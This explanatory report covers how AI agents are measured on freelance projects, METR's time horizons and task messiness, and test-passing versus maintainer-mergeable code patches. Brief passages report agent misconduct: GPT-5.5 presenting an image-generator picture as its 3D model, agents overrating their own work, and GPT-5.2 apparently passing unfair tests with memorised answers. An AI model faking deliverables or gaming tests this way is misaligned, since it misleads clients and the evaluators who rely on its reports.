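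Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which fits 35 successes out of 218 projects. Evaluators had covered only those 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, which would still have been a record. 新智元 reported that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so the partial score had no obvious bias. The government later lifted the restrictions. The current score of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the last 22.

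That record has since been broken too. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported another large gain for Claude Fable 5.2. Some descriptions of the index are well out of date. In mid-November, the *Remote Labor Index* page in Epoch AI's benchmark catalog still put scores in the low single digits.

### What goes wrong in a project

When the index launched, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or cut-off parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or otherwise unusable files in 17.6%. Another 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Many deliverables had more than one fault. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

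The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Manus, for example, made two acceptable Halloween-themed Facebook ads from a client's recipe photos and a coupon code.

The agents' work had improved a good deal by July 2026, and some of the faults had become harder to see. One project supplies a photo and specification table for an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular with cropped corners. The client wants a 3D model of the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, a narrow oval with two pointed ends, and photorealistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. Swapping the stone also means redesigning the prongs that hold it. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier AI models, but on close inspection its simple rounded prongs looked unprofessional. Jewelers often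 put V-shaped prongs over a marquise stone's points, which chip easily.

Another project is for an apartment renovation. The client supplies a scanned property plan, photos of the site and some measurements. The brief in the paper asks for all of the following:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three images, a board of materials and a 3D model
- six furniture layouts as separate PDFs, plus one drawing file containing all of them
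- plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the chosen layout
- a clean, scaled tracing of the original plan

The property plan is metric, but the furniture layouts have to be in feet and inches. The toilet has to be mounted on the wall where the client marked. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the work, according to Epoch AI.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model itself was a malformed shape without surface textures, and the room in the picture didn't appear in any of the drawings. Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three new AI models. Even so, the Center for AI Safety says that a client wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's apartment plans, its ring or the tree-care advertisement it made for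 a third project.

### How much of the rise came from better models

The testers changed the setup between October 2025 and July 2026, so the jump from 2.5% to 15.8% combines better models with better working conditions. The main differences were:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; OpenHands or Scale AI's computer-use scaffold for the others | Claude Code or Codex, with a computer-use tool |
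| Time limit | One hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Graphics processor | None listed | One Nvidia A100 when a project needs it |
| Applications | Few relevant ones installed | More than 30 installed |
| Review before delivery | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

The higher spending limit may matter less than it seems, since no agent at launch reached $30 and the average attempt cost $2.34. In Mazeika and colleagues' launch tests, GPT-5 completed two projects when it could operate a desktop and four when it had only a command line, so more tools didn't automatically help.

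The critic agent may have made a bigger difference. The Center for AI Safety says agents tend to overrate their own work, so in July a critic agent opened each deliverable, took screenshots and checked it against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much.

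More time and software probably weren't enough on their own. The testers told Epoch AI that they had installed more applications and greatly extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. Both ran in Claude Code in July with a critic and the same time limit. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but Anthropic charges more for it, and the testers set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish. Most of Fable 5's 18 extra successes are therefore probably due to the model. Opus 4.8 completed ten more projects than Opus 4.6 had in February, and that gain could come from the model, the setup or both. By this estimate, better models account for at least 18 of the 28 projects gained since February, but the split is rough, partly because a stronger model may also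 make better use of a critic's comments.

Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup, or Fable 5 in the old one, would give firmer evidence of what caused the improvement. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use an agent today, since anyone can add a critic, but it matters a lot for forecasts because testers can go from no critic to a critic only once. Part of the gain may come from such one-time changes to the test, so the Center overstates its case when it says the trend "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing.

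The larger budgets also make it harder to say what an agent saves. Mazeika and colleagues define a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which AI would reduce the cost of completing all the projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

For each project, *H* is the freelancer's price and *A* is the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt. If every agent fails, *A* is infinite and the freelancer's price counts instead. The formula leaves out the cost of checking the work and of any failed attempts. Leaving out failed attempts made little difference when they cost $2.34 each, but it could matter a lot with a limit of $150.

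As with time, trying an agent first saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's price. At a 15.8% success rate, the combined cost must be below about $32 for a $200 project and $100 for a $633 one. Most Fable 5 runs may cost far less than the limit, but one that cost close to $150 wouldn't be worth it for either project unless there were good reason to expect success.

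### The AI judge that was too generous

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and judged whether a client would accept the AI-made version. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then tried it on two models whose work it hadn't judged before.

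The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It therefore accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's deliverables that the humans had rejected. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But a reader who saw only the judge's scores would have thought GPT-5.5 was already doing better than Fable 5 later did with human evaluators.

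The Center says this is because judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. For example, someone has to open the apartment's 3D model and look at it from several sides to discover that GPT-5.5's picture is fake. An agent that can't operate the software well enough to build the model probably can't inspect it properly either.

The critic loop may have made the problem worse, though the Center doesn't discuss this. In July, agents revised their work until an AI critic raised no more objections. This would tend to remove the faults that an AI can detect and leave the ones it can't, so a second AI would find fewer faults than a human would. If so, the judge's adjustment, which was based on older work produced without the loop, would no longer hold.

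### Long projects were no harder than short ones

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how many hours the freelancers reported spending on them. Each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. A time horizon like METR's makes sense only if success falls with length, so the Center decided not to calculate one for the index.

The reason seems to be that, across such varied work, how long a task takes a person is only loosely related to how hard it is for an agent. Current agents still can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a fast game, which a professional can sometimes do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

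The finding is imprecise. If the 240 projects were divided into five equal groups, Fable 5 would have about eight successes in each group of 48. The 95% interval for that success rate is about 9% to 30%, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. The groups also mix fields, so long projects could still be harder than short ones within a field such as 3D modeling. In GDPval, where most tasks involve office documents, win rates did fall steadily as tasks got longer.

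### Objections to the index

Critics have mostly questioned how much the index covers. Epoch AI points out that there is far more remote work than the index contains, and that it leans toward multimedia because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result. The index also leaves out writing because AI could already do it, which lowers the score. If writing made up a tenth of a broader index and agents succeeded at 80% of it, the best success rate at launch would have been about 10%, four times the published figure.

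Mazeika and colleagues reply that they excluded whole categories and never removed an individual project because a model had solved it. They also argue that earlier benchmarks had the opposite bias, toward programming, research and writing, while freelance work is much more varied. This is true if you count the categories on Upwork, as they did, but they acknowledge that the jobs posted there lean more toward software. The index is a good test of design and media work, but that is a narrower range of work than its name implies.

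The agents also work with unsuitable tools. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a popular design program, don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers use, so the agents use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. At launch, the command-line scaffold steered agents toward Google's Veo 3 for video. As Epoch AI notes, those agents inherited Veo's weaknesses, including its trouble with written text, so the model under test wasn't always to blame for a failed video.

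Another objection is that the agent can't ask the client anything. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that vague freelance briefs are one reason scores are so much lower than on GDPval, and Bing Liu, Scale AI's research director, told Tech Brew that agents struggle with ambiguous requirements. But missing information is unlikely to explain most failures. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained everything needed for the job, and dropped work that requires talking to the client. The apartment brief is several times longer than many real requests. Still, a freelancer could have sent the client a sketch of the ring and asked about the prongs. Epoch AI considers the setup more realistic for freelancing than for office work, because a freelancer usually starts with little background.

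The scoring is all or nothing. An apartment project with one bad floor plan counts the same as an empty folder, although a client might use the rest. Mazeika and colleagues track partial progress with the Elo ratings, but these only rank agents and don't measure how much of a project a person could keep. Scale AI interpreted the launch result as a sign that, for now, AI would mostly help workers rather than replace them. Agents failed nearly all the projects on their own, which supports the claim about replacement, but nobody tested whether freelancers work faster or better with an agent's help.

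Finally, one person's work sets the standard for each project. The team accepted only freelance work that a reasonable client would accept, so the freelancer's work passes by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse, or choose a style that the evaluators like less, and score below 100%. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test this, so there is no human score to compare with Fable 5's 15.8%. They told evaluators to forgive faults that the original shares, which helps when the freelancer was careless. But when the freelancer was unusually good, the agent has to match work that many professionals couldn't.

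## METR's messiness analysis: how far coding tasks resemble real work

METR's time horizon relies on agents succeeding less often on tasks that take people longer. This pattern is strong in METR's own software tasks, but the Center for AI Safety didn't find it in its freelance projects. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, so METR tried to measure how much the tidiness helps the agents.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

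*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three sets. The first set has 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The second has 97 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from a minute to 30 hours. The third has seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores all the tasks.

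METR paid skilled professionals to do the longer tasks and timed its own staff on the very short ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. An ordinary average would be two and a half hours. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks that had no usable attempts.

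Each model tries each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%.

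Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people 24 minutes and 20% of those that take 10 hours. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it crosses 50% at the geometric mean of the two times, √(24 × 600) = 120 minutes, which is the agent's time horizon. The same curve (with *β* at about 0.86) predicts 65% success on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The agent's horizon at 80% reliability is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real models.

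A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

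From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than the horizon of any particular model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' horizons together.

### Sixteen features of messy work

To compare their tasks with real work, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to be more common in real jobs and to cause trouble for agents. The features fall roughly into five groups:

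- Origin: the task comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified, or an unusual constraint rules out the routine solution.
- Cost of mistakes: the agent can run out of something, such as guesses; it can't easily return to the starting point; or an early error could permanently lower its score.
- Surroundings: the situation changes even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell what the agent's own actions caused; an opponent exploits weaknesses; or the agent has to coordinate several things in real time.
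- Goal: the scoring isn't fully automatic; the agent doesn't know exactly how the scoring works; the result has to serve an unstated purpose; or the agent has no ready way to check its answer.
- Extra work: the agent has to find out things it couldn't have known, modify itself or build its own tools, or improve its own general abilities.

The paper illustrates the unstated purpose with a task in which an agent has to train a good small language model. The instructions specify how accurate the model must be, but the agent is supposed to realize without being told that a model that took a minute to produce each word fragment would be useless even if it met the target.

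Two METR contractors and a researcher marked whether each of the 16 features was present in every task from the two longer sets. A task's messiness score is the number of features present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks even after the researchers accounted for task length. Across the 97 tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. If the 65% success rate in the example above applies to one-hour tasks of average messiness, the agent would succeed on about 26% of one-hour tasks with a messiness score of 8. Messiness explained about a quarter of the differences in success rate between tasks that length did not explain.

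This line can't be extended to real research. At a messiness score of 12, it would put the same agent's success rate below zero, so the relationship must flatten out somewhere. METR had no tasks in that range, so it couldn't establish where.

The score is also crude. For one feature, raters have to guess whether a fairly weak professional would have more than a one-in-five chance of making a permanently damaging error in the first half of the task. The paper doesn't report how often the three raters agreed. All the features count equally, though some overlap. A task with a fixed number of guesses could earn one point because guesses are limited, another because the agent can't start again, and a third because a wasted guess can't be recovered. A task that serves an unstated purpose, which comes up in nearly every office job, earns only one point for that.

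Some features were also too rare for the analysis to reveal much about them. Few tasks had scarce resources, changing surroundings or heavy penalties for a single mistake, and none required an agent to work with other autonomous agents. Kwa and colleagues chose features they thought would hurt the models of the time, so they warn that the analysis may overstate how much messiness lowers performance and may fit later models less well.

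One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. The researchers took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned the "AR report", while the file used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. The rise may be luck, since there were only about a hundred runs. If the researchers split them evenly between the two versions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

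### Lower scores but similar progress

Kwa and colleagues found no sign that success rates had stalled on messier tasks while rising on cleaner ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. A stall on the messier tasks would be expected if messy work were a barrier that better models couldn't overcome.

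Forecasts depend heavily on whether messiness shortens horizons by a constant factor or slows their growth. If it makes every model's horizon ten times shorter, and horizons double every seven months, models make up the difference in about 23 months, so each milestone arrives about two years late. Slower growth would cause a much longer delay. Starting from o1's 39-minute horizon, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, after about 4.8 years. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would take 9.6 years.

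The evidence for equal progress is limited because no task in the messier group scores above 8 for messiness, so the comparison is between clean tasks and slightly less clean ones. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so few short tasks have high scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work an AI would have to do to replace a software engineer.

### Who takes eight hours?

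None of the 16 features covers context, meaning what an experienced employee knows that isn't in the instructions. Kwa and colleagues studied context separately, using five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of METR's own code repositories, all of which METR staff had resolved in their normal work. They split one issue in two because it raised unrelated problems. They gave the issues to three models from 2024 and had outside contractors attempt some of them. The people who maintain the code graded the results as if they were reviewing a colleague's work.

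| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Grade for contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a script that crashed with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Half of the issue that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |

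A grade of 1 means the maintainers could use the work as it was, 0.75 means they had only quibbles, and 0.25 means it needed changes first. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and on the last issue 113 minutes of contractor work didn't produce an acceptable result.

The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes. On the example curve, a model with o1's horizon should succeed at about 85% of five-minute tasks and about 32% of 93-minute tasks. None of the three models succeeded in about 30 attempts, eight of them by o1. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one asked what DVC was (a program for managing data files). The models knew the tools but had trouble working within a large existing codebase.

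METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. By the same logic, an eight-hour task would take a skilled outsider eight hours. Someone who knows the code would take about 27 to 96 minutes if they work 5 to 18 times faster.

That conversion is probably too harsh for long tasks. In the table, the contractors' extra time is fairly steady, between 64 and 93 minutes, even though one issue took the maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project than a multiplier. If it is fixed, a task that takes an outsider eight hours would take an insider between six and seven. Four issues are too few to settle which reading is right, and the longest one, which took a maintainer nearly four hours, has no contractor time. METR's benchmark tasks also require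 little background by design, so knowing a project would help less with them than with these issues.

This difference affects which tasks are worth delegating. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a submission. By the rule given earlier, a maintainer saves time by delegating a five-minute job only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time. Contractors took eight minutes to grade a submission, so a 10% success rate would be enough for an outsider facing 81 minutes of work. The maintainers' real threshold is probably somewhat below 70%, because easier issues took less time to grade, but an agent can clearly be useful to a newcomer on work where it would waste a maintainer's time.

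### The estimates in 2026

METR estimated o3's horizon at 110 minutes in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In January 2026, she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

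These later figures are very rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time, and few of its tasks were long enough. Many of the longest tasks also have estimated human completion times instead of measured ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

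Choices in the analysis affect the results more as models succeed at nearly all the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

Counting failed human attempts makes an even bigger difference. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original paper, only 286 succeeded, and METR left out the failures when calculating how long tasks take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the trend is much more robust than the individual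 horizons.

Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, progress may not be steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

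METR has tried to discourage readers from taking the numbers too literally. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors pointed out that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 varied tasks of each length. The author also doubted that anyone could say what a three-year horizon would mean. A person on a three-year project works with colleagues and gets feedback from a manager, and METR's tasks involved neither.

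Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer work that depends on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. At the time, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of one to three minutes on this visual work.

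### Longer tasks and companies' own work

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of the complaints about the tidiness of its tasks. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models design a test of AI abilities and METR's researchers judge it. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

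AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own staff's work, and these are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from the models' general benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

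Some of this gap may come from whose time the companies count. If they count the time of employees who know the code, adjusting for the contractors' slowdown of 5 to 18 times would reduce OpenAI's gap to a factor of roughly 2 to 7. The horizons are also extrapolated, not measured by METR, and they lie in the range where METR considers even its measurements unreliable.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A fixed difference in whose time counts can't explain the slower growth. If the slowdown is real, progress on messy work is lagging, a pattern that Kwa and colleagues looked for and didn't find. But four months is a short period, and employees probably give their agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would slow the horizon's growth even if the agents were improving as fast as before.

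## Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers would accept

Nearly all coding benchmarks and most of METR's tasks use automated grading. For code, this usually means running tests, which are short programs that call the new code and check what it does. Tests are good at catching code that doesn't work, but the maintainers of a software project also reject working code for many reasons.

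### How tests grade a patch

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. Someone who wants to change the code writes a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer reviews it and may ask for changes before merging it into the project.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from pull requests that fixed issues in 12 Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch has to pass every test, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix. Others pass both before and after the fix, and catch damage to other features. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check the problems for fairness and kept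 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that somebody else would make. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and that others accept an answer that is only superficially right. For example, a function that should list unpaid invoices by date will pass a test with a single invoice even if it never sorts them. SWE-bench also runs only some of each project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that running all of them lowered success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

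Even thorough tests check only what the code does. They miss absent documentation, code that other programmers can't follow, patches that come without their own tests, and patches that don't fit the project. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a framework for building websites, checks whether models use the framework's own methods, because code that reimplements those methods can also pass the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the right method unprompted in 26 of 63 runs (41%), compared with 8% to 35% for earlier models.

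### METR's review of 15 patches

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review of the same patches. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python code. METR took the issues from its randomized trial, in which the projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

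The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its runs. METR's researchers then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
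| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting any characters. This is hard because computers store many emoji as several codes in a row. The agent's function passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the human version. But the agent didn't use an existing function that counts characters, and it added checks that the project didn't need. It also wrote inadequate tests and documentation and broke the formatting rules. METR guessed that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

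METR estimated that a patch that had passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time the original work took. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These estimates are very rough. The researchers had the finished human version to compare with, and a developer without one might need longer.

None of the four patches that passed was mergeable, but four patches are weak evidence of how often passing patches are mergeable. By the Wilson formula used earlier for the Remote Labor Index, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 49%. Both projects also have very high standards for documentation and testing because hundreds of people contribute to them. A company might accept the same patches in a small internal tool.

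### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches

METR's own staff did the reviewing in August, but for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI patches.

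The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections were probably a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR adjusted for these rejections by dividing the AI's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers reject about a third of good patches, a model with a 34% acceptance rate may be writing good patches 50% of the time.

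After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share of patches that passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% without the correction, or 33% with it. Maintainers would therefore accept about four in ten of the patches that pass, or nearly six in ten with the correction. METR rounds the rejected share to "roughly half".

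The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. The 95% interval for the human acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%, so the gap could be from 15 to 29 points. The gap varied a lot between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench problems don't differ much in length, but the difference between the estimates is large.

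Some patches that passed the tests still didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce an acceptable patch, but more of its failures were only about code quality. That is progress, because a patch with only code quality problems usually takes less work to fix than one that doesn't work.

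METR found weaker evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release. The study therefore provides little evidence about the trend, and the newest model it included was over a year old by December 2026.

### Tests that reject correct patches

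Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems (27.6% of the total) that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention. For example, one issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which label the kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can write a good fix, give the function a different name, and fail before any test checks what the fix does.

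In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one pull request fixed three issues with the same mathematical function, but the benchmark describes only one of them and tests all three. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests are a common cause of failure. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, 82 flawed problems would be 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

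Some models seem to have passed unfair tests by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the issue. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added a parameter with that name. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but this finding also casts doubt on its models' successes.

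METR's maintainers looked at some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. A strict test does harm only when the patch is otherwise good, and most failed patches in METR's sample probably had real faults, which would help explain the low count. METR also didn't choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a rate of up to 18%.

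OpenAI's audit can't be used to estimate how often tests accept bad patches, because it covered problems that o3 tended to fail. OpenAI later checked SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, for both errors. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

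The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

### When a benchmark makes both errors

It's tempting to think that strict and lax tests cancel out. They can, but only for a model of a certain strength. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and its tests reject a quarter of the mergeable patches and pass half of the others. Two models submit one patch for each problem:

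| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mergeable patches | 40 | 80 |
| Mergeable patches that pass | 30 | 60 |
| Other patches | 60 | 20 |
| Other patches that pass | 30 | 10 |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 70% |

The benchmark overrates the weaker model by 20 points and underrates the stronger one by 10. It also hides most of the progress, since the share of mergeable patches doubled while the score rose by only 10 points. In general,

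score = *g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*a*

where *g* is the share of patches that are mergeable, *r* is the share of mergeable patches that the tests reject, and *a* is the share of other patches that they pass. Each extra point of *g* adds only 1 − *r* − *a* points to the score, which is a quarter of a point here. The errors cancel when *g* is two thirds.

Repairing only the strict tests would raise the scores to 70% and 90%, moving the weaker model's score even further from the truth. Removing unfair rejections makes a benchmark a better test of whether code works, but it can make the score a worse guide to how much of that code a project could use.

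This also explains how METR and OpenAI can both be right. The models in METR's study wrote many patches that worked but weren't good enough to merge, so lax tests had more effect than strict ones. As models improve, they write fewer bad patches that tests could pass by mistake, so strict tests cause a larger share of the remaining grading errors.

### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has built a benchmark meant to reduce both errors. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing tests and a rubric for their own projects. Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero.

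An AI model can adapt the tests to the agent's code so that the benchmark doesn't reject good patches over a name like `get_annotation`. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they detect the bug.

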